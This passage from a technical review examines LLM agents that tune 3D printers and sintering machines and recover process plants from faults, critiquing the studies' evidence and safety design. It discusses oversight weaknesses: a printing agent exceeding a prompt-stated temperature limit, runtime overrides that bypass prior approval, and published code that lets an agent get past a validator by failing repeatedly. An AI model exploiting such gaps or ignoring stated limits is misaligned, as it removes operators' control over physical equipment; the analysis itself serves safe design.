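The temperature limit has the same weakness. The published instructions for the planning agent forbid raising the nozzle above 205°C, but in a test with TPU, a flexible plastic, the agent chose 220°C. The researchers may have used a different limit for TPU, since they published only one version of the instructions. Either way, the limit was a sentence in a prompt, and nothing they describe would have enforced it. The firmware's maximum temperature is usually far too high to protect a PLA part.

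For every setting on its list, then, the agent had execution authority. AgentAM only gives advice, yet its server enforces firmer limits.

### The comparison with engineers

Jadhav and colleagues asked 14 engineers to identify the defects in the wrench, layer by layer. The paper describes a group ranging from people with basic exposure to 3D printing to specialists, although Wevolver's *AI saves 3D prints in real time* (2026), a reprint of the university's article, calls all 14 experts. The researchers compared the engineers' and the model's answers with separate annotations by experts.

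The model agreed well with the experts about extrusion problems and stringing. The engineers more often reported rare defects, such as cracks, that the experts didn't confirm. In two layers, the model reported separation before the experts marked it. The researchers interpret this as an early warning, but it could also have been a false alarm that later turned out to be right, and two cases are too few to tell.

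The model agreed well with the experts on extrusion problems and stringing, but the experts marked both on almost every layer, so a program that always reported them would also have scored well. Warping is a harder test. In the published annotations, the model reported it on at least 11 layers, and the experts marked it on only 3 of those. Such false alarms matter more here than in a system that only advises, because the agent may change a setting to correct a defect that isn't there.

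*Large Language Models Monitor and Control Additive Manufacturing* (2024), a conference abstract from the same project, claims that the agents correct common printing problems as well as experienced engineers do. The comparison with the 14 engineers can't support this, because the engineers only named defects and didn't try to correct a print. It is better evidence of how well GPT-4o identifies defects than of how well it decides what to do about them. Newer models may identify defects better, especially as the researchers had to compress the images to fit GPT-4o's limits.

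### Did the corrections make stronger parts?

The 2024 paper judges the corrected wrench by its appearance, and it does look much better than an uncorrected one. The researchers also printed single-layer squares in PLA and TPU, pausing after each quarter. They measured the result as

occupancy = occupied pixels / total pixels

which is the share of the intended area that plastic covers. It rose during both prints. However, too much plastic also covers the area, so this measure can't distinguish a good layer from an overfilled one.

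The 2025 journal version added crushing tests on four shapes and a second printer, a Creality Ender 3. According to Fabbaloo, a square structure's maximum load was five times as great with the agent's corrections. The ratio was 2.5 for an auxetic structure (one that narrows when squeezed), 1.6 for a hexagonal cell and 1.3 for a hemisphere. Wevolver gives only the largest figure, 5.06 times.

These gains are relative to the same shapes printed without the agent. Large gains are easier when the starting settings are poor, and the researchers had deliberately fitted a 1 mm nozzle, which is wider than the printers' standard profiles assume. If the test shapes also started with too little plastic, as the wrench did, an operator could have achieved much of the improvement by correcting the flow once before printing. A comparison with parts from a printer that an experienced operator had already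 tuned would be more useful. On such a printer, the agent's corrections might add little strength, or the pauses might even reduce it by letting each layer cool before the next is printed.

### The later version waits for approval

*Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 33 "skills" for engineering agents, which the same group released in November 2026. A skill is a folder of written instructions and programs that an agent loads when a request requires it. The library is designed for Anthropic's Claude. One of the skills is a new version of LLM-3D Print.

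In the library's example, an engineer notices that layer 140 looks stringy and asks what to change. The agent reads the images and the printer's state, identifies the likely cause and proposes changes within safety bounds. It waits for approval before applying them and logs every change.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues give no reason for adding the approval step. Writing about agents in general, they say that those left to work alone make mistakes engineers can't accept, such as arithmetic errors and wrong units. They also write that the skills don't replace an engineer's sign-off on safety-critical decisions. But they don't connect either remark to the printer or to the unwanted shutdowns in the earlier tests.

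The new version also has no published test results. It isn't among the library's five case studies, and the example of layer 140 only illustrates how the researchers intend people to use it. They acknowledge that somebody still has to measure whether agents follow the skills' instructions. The paper doesn't specify whether the printer's bounds and wait for approval exist only as instructions or whether ordinary code holds each command until a person agrees. An agent could ignore instructions, just as it could have ignored the 205°C limit, but it couldn't skip an approval step enforced by code.

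Approving proposals could also become tiring. GPT-4o reported at least three defects on nearly every wrench layer for which the researchers published its findings. If a newer model reported defects as often, a person would have to consider a proposal after almost every layer. At one minute per proposal, reviewing a 100-layer build would take more than an hour and a half. The skill is probably more practical when a person asks about a particular problem, as in the library's example.

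### Choosing the settings for the next build

In August 2026, Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani reported in *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* that they had given an agent a slower task, choosing printer settings to make nylon parts stiffer and stronger. The agent used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and the printer was an SLS4All Inova Mk1, a low-cost laser sintering machine they had assembled from a kit.

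The agent stores its earlier results in PostgreSQL, a relational database, and uses MCP tools to look up material data, past builds and test results. For a new powder, it can first print a grid of 25 small patches, each with different settings, to find out roughly which settings work. It then proposes settings for a full build. A screen shows the user the proposed settings and the model's reasoning, and the user starts the build.

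The machine prints a batch of standard test bars, which cool overnight. The researchers then pull some bars apart and bend others in a testing machine. The measurements go back into the database, and the user asks the agent to improve on them. One round therefore takes at least a day, compared with under a minute in LLM-3D Print.

The clearest example involves Nylon 11 Onyx, a powder made by Sinterit. The agent varied three main settings: the laser energy per millimetre of track, the overlap between neighbouring laser passes, and the temperature of the powder surface. The main result was the tensile modulus, a measure of how strongly a bar resists stretching.

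| Batch | Laser energy (mJ/mm) | Overlap | Surface temperature | Tensile modulus (MPa) | Tensile strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 36 | 50% | 186°C | 934 | 15.7 |
| P | 32 | 33% | 186°C | 827 | 16.6 |
| Q | 32 | 50% | 186°C | 1,323 | 22.1 |
| R | 34 | 50% | 188°C | 1,571 | 36.3 |

Batch O warped badly during the build, and only three bars were good enough to test. For batch P, the agent reduced the energy and the overlap. The modulus, a measure of stiffness, fell by 11%, but the strength rose slightly and the researchers got enough sound bars for bending tests, which batch O had not provided.

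Because the agent had changed two settings at once, batch P alone couldn't show which of them had made the bars less stiff. For batch Q, the agent restored the overlap to 50% and left the energy unchanged, and the modulus rose by 60%, so the low overlap was probably the cause. For batch R, the agent raised both energy and temperature. The modulus rose by another 19% and the strength by 64%, but it is unclear how much each change contributed.

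The final modulus was 94% of the 1,680 MPa on the manufacturer's data sheet, but the final strength was only 66% of the advertised 55 MPa. Pak and colleagues describe the final properties as comparable to those on the data sheet, which is fair for the modulus but generous for the strength. Part of the gap may be due to the machine, because this powder works best in a printer filled with nitrogen.

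A person reviewing the proposal for batch P could have asked the agent to change one setting at a time, which would have taken a few minutes and might have saved a day. The paper doesn't mention any case where the user rejected or edited a proposal, so it can't show how much the review contributed.

The agent later tuned the settings for a mixture of two kinds of Nylon 12. Between the last two batches, it raised only the surface temperature, from 168 to 172°C, after the user asked for more even properties across the machine. The best tensile strength rose from 35.2 to 44.4 MPa, and fewer bars had brittle ends. This step is more convincing than the move from Q to R because only one of the main settings changed.

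### How much the batches prove

All these figures are for the best bar in each batch, not the average. Batch O had 3 testable bars, while batches Q and R each had up to 14 for the tensile test. This difference can make the improvement look larger, because the best of many bars is usually better than the best of a few. With normally distributed results, the best of 3 bars is expected to be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 14 about 1.7. Some of the gain from O to R would therefore be expected even if the agent had changed nothing.

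The best bar is also a poor guide to the worst part a customer might receive. In several batches, the stiffest bars came from the side of the machine nearest the recoater, the device that spreads the powder. Bars on the opposite side fused poorly, and one from batch Q broke before the test. The researchers suspect uneven heating. A factory would need the average and lowest values as well, and it might gain more from fixing the heaters than from trying another round of settings.

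Results also varied widely when the main settings stayed the same. Before using the agent, Pak and colleagues had tuned the machine by hand with a glass-filled nylon. Four of those batches had the same laser energy, overlap and surface temperature, and their best moduli were 1,040, 1,609, 1,981 and 2,817 MPa. The researchers discarded the highest because they couldn't reproduce it, but the other three still differ by a factor of almost two. Other settings, or the layout of the bars, may have changed between these batches, but the difference is about as large as the whole improvement from P to R, which is a factor of about 1.9. Repeating batches O to R at the same settings would show how much of that improvement is real.

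The study also lacks a controlled comparison. Manual tuning took 14 batches and the agent took four for Nylon 11, but the manual batches used a different powder and also served to calibrate a newly built machine. The agent could consult those results before it started. To measure the agent's contribution, researchers would have to give an engineer and an ordinary optimization program the same powder, starting data and number of batches.

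### Settings that can change after approval

A person can check the settings on the screen before the build, but the agent also has "runtime override" tools that let it change the surface temperature, powder spreading and laser energy while the machine is running. Pak and colleagues include these tools so that the agent can deal with problems during a build. They don't report using the tools in any of the batches, and they describe no limits or approval step for them.

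These tools weaken the earlier review, because someone who approves 186°C has approved only the starting temperature if the agent may later raise it to 195°C. Some of the largest gains in strength accompanied a change of 2 to 4 degrees, so a few degrees in the wrong direction could presumably do as much harm. If an override changed the temperature but the database kept the planned one, the agent would also draw the wrong conclusion from the test bars.

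The skill library's version of this system has firmer limits. An ordinary program suggests the settings, keeps the surface at least 3°C below the powder's melting peak and restricts how far one batch can move from the best result so far. The program uses Bayesian optimization, a standard method for problems where each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to past results and calculates the expected improvement for each possible setting *x*:

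EI(*x*) = E[max(*f*(*x*) − *f*\*, 0)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the uncertain strength at that setting, *f*\* is the best strength so far, and E is the average over the uncertainty. A setting can score well either because the model predicts a strong part or because the prediction is uncertain enough that the part might be very strong.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested the program on the records of the manual tuning. At 11 points in the sequence, they hid all later batches and asked for three suggestions. None of the 33 suggestions matched the engineers' next batch on all three settings, though some moved in the same direction. For example, after the first three batches, every suggestion raised the overlap to 50%, as the engineers did. Nobody printed the suggestions, and the engineers' choices weren't necessarily the best, so the test doesn't show whether the program would have done better or worse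 than the engineers.

### The model as a guide to an optimizer

Another study from Carnegie Mellon, *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), tests how GPT-5.2 and an optimizer can share the work of choosing settings for plastic parts before printing. The March 2026 system has no knowledge graph and doesn't control a printer. It recommends one configuration, consisting of the part's orientation and 13 settings, such as layer height and whether to print supports.

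The central component is an evaluator, an ordinary program that slices the part and estimates how well it will print. It rejects configurations that are likely to fail, for example because an overhang would collapse. It scores the others on quality (80%), printing time (10%) and cost of plastic (10%), and lower scores are better. It also lists problems such as a risk of stringing or weak bonds between layers.

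GPT-5.2 reads this list, picks the most important problem and proposes up to two changes from a fixed menu. Another program translates them into a violation score *V*(*x*), which is 0 for a configuration that follows the proposal and approaches 1 for one that contradicts it. The optimizer then replaces its usual measure of expected improvement, α(*x*), with

α′(*x*) = α(*x*) exp(−η*V*(*x*))

where η is a positive constant that determines how much influence the model has. Suppose the main problem is an unsupported overhang and the model proposes turning on supports. Configurations with supports keep their full value, while those without lose some of theirs. In the same step, the optimizer may change only the settings that the model named. The evaluator then tests the new configuration, and the cycle repeats 40 times after 16 initial trials.

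Samani and Atkeson compared six methods on 100 simple parts from an online collection. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both several releases old by December 2026, received each part with the same goals and recommended a configuration directly.

| Method | Best of the six | Within 5% of the best | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| Default settings, software chooses orientation | 3% | 15% | 9% |
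| Advice from ChatGPT 5.2 | 8% | 50% | 15% |
| Advice from Gemini 3 Pro | 4% | 48% | 15% |
| Optimizer alone | 7% | 44% | 0% |
| Optimizer guided by GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 0% |

Direct advice from the chat models was usually better than the default settings, but the evaluator flagged it as likely to fail more often. The defaults might be safer for a user who mainly wants a finished part.

The evaluator accounts for the absence of likely failures. The optimizer also had none without the language model, because it treats every configuration the evaluator rejects as infinitely bad. GPT-5.2 helped the optimizer find better configurations in the same number of trials. This didn't require an especially strong model. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 also beat the unguided optimizer on 92% of the parts, as did rules that a human expert had written.

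The comparison strongly favours the guided optimizer. Each chat model gave one answer without feedback, while the optimizer could query the evaluator 56 times. The same evaluator then scored the results, so the optimizer was tested on the measure it had already used to improve its settings. If the evaluator overestimates the danger of stringing, for instance, the optimizer will overcorrect for stringing and still get an excellent score. Letting the chat models read the evaluator's list of problems and try again would have been a fairer test of direct advice.

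The researchers also printed some of the parts on a Prusa i3 MK3S. In their examples, an overhang curled when printed with ChatGPT's settings, and the guided optimizer added supports under it. The optimizer also avoided strings of plastic between two posts. These prints suggest that the evaluator detects some real problems, but the researchers only checked a few parts visually. The 0% figure therefore means that the program predicted no failures, and the actual failure rate on a printer is unknown.

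### Quick corrections or careful reviews

Correcting a print while it runs can save a part that would otherwise be scrapped. A review before the build couldn't have anticipated the disturbance at layer 9 of the wrench. But the agent could act only on the layers that followed, and at a later layer the expert noted that the separation from layer 9 had become prominent. Jadhav and colleagues excluded shifted layers from their tests because changing the settings can't save such a print.

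The agent also has worse evidence during a build, because a camera can't measure strength. The sintering agent could learn that batch R was stronger than batch Q only because somebody had broken the bars. Human review adds little delay between builds, since half an hour spent on a proposal hardly matters when the last batch has taken all night to cool. But if settings change only between builds, a bad setting ruins a whole build before anyone can correct it, as happened with batch O.

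While a person reviews a change during a build, the nozzle sits idle and drips. A sensible compromise would be for a person to approve a range before the build starts. The agent could then adjust the flow between, say, 95% and 110% without asking, and ordinary code would block any change outside those limits and pause the machine until somebody approved it. The range should come from builds that people have already tested, and the log should record the settings actually used. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but it would also suit the sintering machine's runtime overrides.

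Some corrections don't need a language model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States describes a controller for large composite parts that monitors the print with six thermal cameras. When a layer is too hot or too cold, the controller changes the printing speed so the layer reaches the target temperature before the next one covers it. A language model is more useful when the evidence is a photograph of an unfamiliar defect and any of several settings could be the cause. For certified parts, however, qualification rules may fix the settings in advance, leaving the agent nothing to adjust.

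## Fault recovery in process plants: proposals checked before they reach the plant

A bad print usually wastes one part and some machine time. In a process plant, fluids move through connected tanks, reactors and columns to make products such as chemicals, so a fault in one unit soon disturbs the next. Interlocks will stop the plant if the disturbance becomes severe enough, but a stop is expensive. Operators therefore have to use alarms, drawings and procedures to work out what has failed, and then start a spare pump, cut the feed or change a setpoint before the interlocks act.

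Research groups at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg want LLM agents to decide how a plant recovers from faults. Their main rule is that the agent can only propose actions, and a validator must accept each proposal before anything in the plant changes. The agent works within fixed bounds, without a person approving each action. The evidence comes from simulations, except for two experiments with small heaters on laboratory circuit boards.

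### The loop in symbols

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, from June 2026, sets out the loop in three steps. Software first builds a prompt:

*p*ₜ = Φ(*x*ₜ, *f*ₜ, *R*(*K*, *x*ₜ, *f*ₜ), *h*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the state of the plant at time *t*, such as its temperatures and levels, and *f*ₜ is the detected fault. *K* is the knowledge graph, and *R* retrieves the part that concerns this state and fault. The history *h*ₜ contains the reasons for any earlier rejections. Φ combines all of this into one text.

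The language model then proposes an action:

*â*ₜ ~ π(· | *p*ₜ), with *â*ₜ ∈ *A*

The symbol ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution π, so the same prompt can produce different proposals. *A* is the set of actions the agent may propose. Software converts the model's reply into a fixed format, which makes an invented valve or an out-of-range value easy to detect.

Finally, the validator gives its verdict:

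*z*ₜ = *V*(*x*ₜ, *â*ₜ, *K*, *M*)

*M* is either a set of rules about which operating modes can follow one another or a digital twin. If the verdict is "accept", the software applies the action. Otherwise it adds the reason to *h*ₜ and asks the model again. When the agent has used up its attempts, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over, such as a shutdown sequence or a call to an operator.

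The retries depend on good feedback. The groups recommend that each rejection message include the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator involved. They also suggest counting how often the agent repeats the same kind of mistake, instead of just counting attempts.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the knowledge graph's ontology, which combines five parts based on engineering standards, covering equipment, functions, operating modes, equations and faults. An agent can follow links from a fault to the operating modes it rules out, and from a mode to the valves and pumps it needs. The software retrieves these facts with query templates written in advance. Fixed templates avoid a risk in Khan and colleagues' 3D printing system, where the model wrote each query itself and could leave out a condition.

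### Choosing a route, changing setpoints, or both

The right validator depends on what the agent has to decide.

| The agent's task | Suitable validator | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a route between operating modes | Symbolic, with many retries | Wrong route, wrong or invented equipment |
| Adjust setpoints | Simulation-based, with few retries | Targets the plant can't reach, slow recovery |
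| Choose a mode, then adjust its setpoints | Symbolic for the mode, simulation-based for the setpoints | Confusing the two stages |

The groups illustrate the choice of a route with a mixing module, a simulation of a laboratory unit in Hamburg. The module fills three tanks in turn and then empties them one after another into a fourth. A main pump normally moves the liquid, with a bypass pump as an alternative. Engineers describe the module as a state machine, a diagram of its operating modes and the permitted changes between them. If the main pump fails, the agent has to find a route that uses the bypass pump and switch on the right equipment in each mode.

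A symbolic validator checks such a proposal against the diagram and the equipment list. It checks that each mode can follow the previous one, that the named valves and pumps exist, and that the settings match the mode. Ordinary code can do this almost instantly and always gives the same result for the same proposal. Sometimes the correct action is to stay on the normal route. In the tutorial's version of the module, for example, a clogged main line requires the bypass, but a faulty sensor doesn't.

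In the groups' other example, the task is to adjust setpoints for a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Ordinary feedback controllers maintain the reactor's temperature, liquid level and inflow by adjusting a cooling valve, an outlet pump and an inlet valve. The agent may propose new setpoints for the three controllers but doesn't move the valves itself. The simulation can introduce three faults: fouling (deposits that reduce heat transfer to the cooling jacket), a weak outlet pump, and a cooling valve stuck near its closed position.

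Most real plants need both kinds of decision. A plant that switches to a smaller pump, for example, may also need a lower flow setpoint. If the simulation then rejects the agent's first flow value, the agent should keep the smaller pump and try another value. The software therefore has to track which stage the agent has reached.

The groups also consider an LLM agent the wrong tool for plants where a table of rules already gives the answer, processes that need a response within milliseconds, and plants with only a few known faults.

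### A setpoint that only simulation rejects

Suppose the reaction in the stirred tank gives off 100 kilowatts of heat (the numbers here are invented). A clean cooling jacket could remove 120 kilowatts with its valve fully open, but fouling has reduced this to 80. The controller has already opened the valve fully, so it cannot increase the cooling further, and the temperature is still rising.

The agent proposes lowering the temperature setpoint by five degrees. A symbolic validator accepts this because the setpoint exists, the new value is within its permitted range, and the current operating mode allows the change. But the cooling valve can't open any further, so the lower setpoint doesn't increase cooling, and the reaction still gives off 20 kilowatts more heat than the jacket can remove.

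A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into the digital twin, applies the new setpoint and calculates what happens next. The simulated temperature keeps rising, so the validator rejects the proposal and reports that the cooling valve is saturated. The agent then proposes reducing the inflow by a quarter. If the heat falls in proportion, the reaction gives off 75 kilowatts, which the jacket can remove. The plant makes less product but keeps running. Vyas and colleagues published a run in which an agent dealt with fouling in the same way.

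An engineer could also catch this mistake without a simulation by writing a rule that blocks lower temperature setpoints whenever the cooling valve is fully open. The digital twin is more useful for combinations of conditions that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Early tests of the retry loop

In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2024) tested an early version on a physical heater, with no knowledge graph or digital twin. The agent had to switch the heater off above 27°C and on below 25°C. Over 40 minutes, GPT-3.5 made the right choice 60% of the time on its first attempt and 85% after retries. GPT-4o was right on its first attempt 99.6% of the time, so retries could add little.

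The validator had to apply the switching rule to reject a wrong choice, and a simple thermostat could have followed that rule without a language model. The test shows that feedback can correct a weak model, but not that controlling the heater requires a language model.

It also shows that a correct decision can come too late. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time after retries, but it made only 128 decisions, or one every 19 seconds. The temperature was outside the range for 1,337 seconds, more than half the test. With the less accurate but faster GPT-3.5, it was outside for 949 seconds.

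In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (July 2025), Vyas and Mercangöz tested the two kinds of decision separately, again without a knowledge graph. For route-finding, they generated random state machines with 4 to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time within five retries. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, succeeded on only 30% of the largest state machines, often because it proposed a route it had already tried. A standard search algorithm would solve all of these problems exactly, so an LLM is useful here only if it also has to interpret what a fault means for the route.

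In the continuous control test, the agent adjusted two heaters to maintain an average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. On the physical equipment, the average error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 degrees with a conventional controller. In simulation, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees, respectively. The physical test was harder for the agent because the heaters kept running while it revised its answer. A decision took 34 seconds on average, and the temperatures had changed by then.

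The models were also poor substitutes for a simulator. In one example, a model's prediction for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high because it treated the whole period as a single step. Such errors are a good reason to have ordinary software run the digital twin.

Two months earlier, Gill, Vyas and colleagues had tested a clogged pipe in the simulated mixing module (*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, 2025). In this version, the right response was to increase the main pump's power. The prompt contained a description of the plant instead of facts from a knowledge graph. With a plain-text description, GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right with one retry, and GPT-4o-mini got 13 right with six. Given the plant's simulation code instead, GPT-4o got 12 right and used about five times as many tokens (the units in which models process text).

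In the published algorithm for this test, if the agent runs out of retries, the software sends its last proposal to the plant even though the validator has rejected it. The paper's general design instead calls for a safety system at this point, with a shutdown procedure or manual intervention. The forced action did no harm in a simulation, but it would be a serious weakness in a factory that copied the code, because the agent could get past the validator by failing often enough.

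### Results with a knowledge graph

Vyas and colleagues added the knowledge graph and tested two small OpenAI models on both plants. They ran each fault ten times and told the agents its type, so the tests don't cover diagnosis.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing module: pump failure, clogging or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing module: weak pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
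| Mixing module: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weak outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck near closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper's totals for the mixing module are 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, which apparently include ten runs without a fault. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 33 seconds per run on the mixing module and 52 seconds on the reactor.

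The stuck cooling valve resembles the saturated-cooling example. GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two retries but always found setpoints that worked. When GPT-4o-mini's first proposal failed, it never found working setpoints within the limit of five retries. Vyas and colleagues counted these runs as failures even if the fallback kept the reactor running, so the score measures the agent's performance and may understate how well the plant did.

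In the weak-pump case, GPT-4o-mini named all the necessary equipment but also switched on the main pump, which should have stayed off. The graph already listed the correct equipment for each mode, so once the agent had chosen a mode, ordinary software could have copied the list and avoided the mistake. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to the equipment on the chosen route, which would have much the same effect.

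### Twenty faults in a larger plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, November 2026) describes the largest test, which used a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant has 8 control loops, 22 alarms, 5 pairs of main and standby pumps, and 11 interlocks that the agent can't change or bypass. The knowledge graph has 680 nodes and 1,157 relations.

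The agent may change setpoints within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start standby pumps, request operations such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It gets up to four attempts at each decision. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking its proposals in 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults. All five start by rejecting commands that the plant's software can't carry out.

| Further check on the proposal | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
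|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Another call to the same language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and digital twin | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers are plant stops. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In the tests with repeated decisions, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other tests, it acted once per fault and again only if a top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. The two sets of tests also differed in the method of diagnosis.

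Three of the four models reduced the stops from 18 to 7 with no further check, so most of the improvement came from the agent and its short list of permitted commands. Many of these successes only required starting a standby pump, which a conventional rule could also do, but Vyas and Mercangöz didn't test one. They also ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

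Validation made a clearer difference when the agent could intervene repeatedly. In one scenario, a drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's liquid level setpoint. The controller then withdrew more liquid, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. When the digital twin was used to check its proposals, the agent reduced the feed and raised the column's top temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

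Asking a language model to check the proposal was the least reliable method. It increased the number of stops in two of the five series by approving some harmful actions and blocking some useful ones. The same model proposed and checked the actions, so it may make the same mistake twice.

### Checking the reasons for an action

The rules in these tests come from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Imperial and the company Refiant. With each proposal, the agent must submit a record of its evidence, the hazard the proposal addresses and the checks the agent has made. Ordinary code then checks whether the record is complete, whether the evidence exists, and whether the plant's procedures give the agent authority to take the action. Failing any one of these checks rules out the action.

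Checking proposals before they reach the plant can stop a bad action that follows from a correct diagnosis. An agent may recognize a loss of cooling but rely on a suspect flow sensor, skip a required step or exceed its authority. The framework has three levels of authority: advising, proposing actions for approval, and acting within fixed bounds. An agent can't raise its own level by arguing that the situation demands it. A request for human help counts as a valid response.

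The rules helped Llama 3.2 most, reducing its stops from 13 to 7. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without a validator, but with the rules it started the standby pump each time. Filling in the record, or the feedback on its mistakes, may have led it to act, so the improvement may not have come from blocking bad actions.

A proposal can satisfy every rule and still harm the plant, so one version adds a 30-minute simulation. For each variable *s* with an upper limit *L*, software calculates the safety margin

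*m* = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* − *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the normal value. Column pressure is normally 1 bar, and an interlock stops the plant at 1.35. At 1.21 bar, the margin is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. The validator rejects a proposal if the simulation crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin falls more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action.

Adding this check didn't reduce the number of stops for GPT-5 nano or Llama. A stricter validator can also block actions that would have helped. If it rejects every proposal, the agent changes nothing and the fault continues until the interlocks stop the plant or someone intervenes.

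Misra and colleagues state that passing their checks does not give a site permission to deploy an agent. The site would still need its own engineering review, safety assessment and approval from an accountable person.

### When the validator is wrong

The digital twin in the acetone tests was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the hidden fault. A real twin has to estimate the plant's condition from sensors, and it may get the fault wrong. Suppose the jacket in the reactor example can remove only 50 kilowatts, but the twin assumes 80. The validator will accept the plan that reduces the heat to 75 kilowatts, and the real reactor will keep getting hotter.

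The groups want LLM agents to handle faults that nobody anticipated, which is one of the main arguments for using them. But Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the digital twin can test actions only against faults that engineers have already modelled, which weakens this argument. The agent might still suggest a sensible action for a new fault, but the twin can't confirm that the action is safe.

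Faults with similar symptoms add to the difficulty. In the acetone tests, the standard diagnosis program ranked an actual fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. An actual fault was always among its top three, so a validator could test a proposal against all three as a precaution.

The agent and the validator are not independent, because the prompt and the verdict both depend on the knowledge graph, *K*. A wrong entry in the graph can therefore cause errors in both. If the graph still lists a bypass line that a technician has removed, the agent may propose using it and a symbolic validator will accept the proposal.

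Some problems also develop after the simulation ends. The validator simulated only 30 minutes ahead, but three of the acetone scenarios took more than two and a half hours to stop the plant when nobody intervened.

The simulated plant was paused while the agent and validator worked. With the digital twin, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds per decision on the researchers' computer. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped after about 414 seconds. In a separate test, the monitoring software needed up to two minutes to confirm this fault, so on a running plant Mistral's average decision would have come too late. GPT-5 nano took 118 seconds with the twin and 28 with the rules, which would have left time to act.

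### The safeguards around the validator

The groups don't rely on the validator alone. For actions that take effect slowly, the tutorial recommends runtime monitoring, in which software continuously compares the plant's behaviour with the twin's prediction. In the reactor example, the twin predicts that reducing the inflow will lower the temperature. If the temperature keeps rising, the software detects the wrong prediction within minutes and can call the fallback.

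The monitoring has to be sensitive enough to notice when a prediction is wrong. In the design by Vyas and colleagues, the monitoring agent doesn't treat expected disturbances after an accepted action as new faults unless they cross a hard safety limit. That avoids false alarms while the plant settles, but it could also hide a wrong prediction. Checking the temperature against a narrow band around its predicted value would reveal the error sooner.

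Vyas and colleagues also suggest validators that allow for uncertainty. Such a validator could test the reactor plan at jacket capacities from 50 to 80 kilowatts and reject the 75-kilowatt plan. The agent would then have to cut the inflow by at least half, which lowers production but is safe across the whole range. The groups haven't published a test of this approach.

Interlocks remain in place whatever the agent proposes. In the acetone simulation, they used the plant's true state, so sensor faults did not affect them. Real interlocks depend on sensors and equipment that can fail. A blocked vent will release too little gas even when an interlock signals it to open fully. In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single permitted action would keep the plant within its limits, so the best response was to escalate, perhaps to a controlled shutdown.

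People are supposed to check the knowledge graph before the agent uses it. The groups consider building the graph the largest cost of deployment, and they say people still need to review safety-critical entries that software extracts from engineering documents. They call this a one-time cost for each plant, but somebody would have to review the affected entries whenever technicians replace a valve or engineers change a limit.

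The groups also consider it essential to log each proposal, the facts retrieved for it, the validator's verdict and the outcome. After an incident, engineers can use the log to find out whether the agent misread correct facts, the graph was wrong or the twin made a bad prediction. The log may also help them trace manipulated plant text that reached the prompt.

A model may behave differently after an update. The groups therefore recommend keeping the model version fixed, recording it with every decision, and replaying past faults with a new version before switching to it. The new model passes if the validator accepts its proposals, even if it words them differently. This test is practical, but it carries over any mistakes in the validator. If the twin overestimates the cooling, a new model could pass by proposing an action that would overheat the real reactor.

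In the groups' design, people do most of their work before a fault occurs, when they set the limits, review the graph and design the fallback. An operator may get involved only after the agent has run out of attempts. In the stirred-tank tests, a run took less than a minute on average, but a slow model in the acetone plant could use up most of the time available. Alerting the operator at the first sign of a fault would give them time to understand the problem while the agent works on it.

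## Agents that operate factory modules directly

In a modular factory, a conveyor links machines that each do one job, so making a single product takes dozens of small commands. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tested LLM agents that issue these commands without a person approving each one (*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, October 2026). All the runs were simulated. The agents had no knowledge graph and used the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model that ran on one workstation graphics card.

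The simulated factory copies a small demonstration line that makes plates carrying up to five wooden blocks. A hexagonal conveyor takes each plate past six modules. One supplies empty plates, two insert blocks, one inspects the result, one removes the blocks from faulty products, and one hands finished plates to a delivery vehicle.

### From a machine function to a tool

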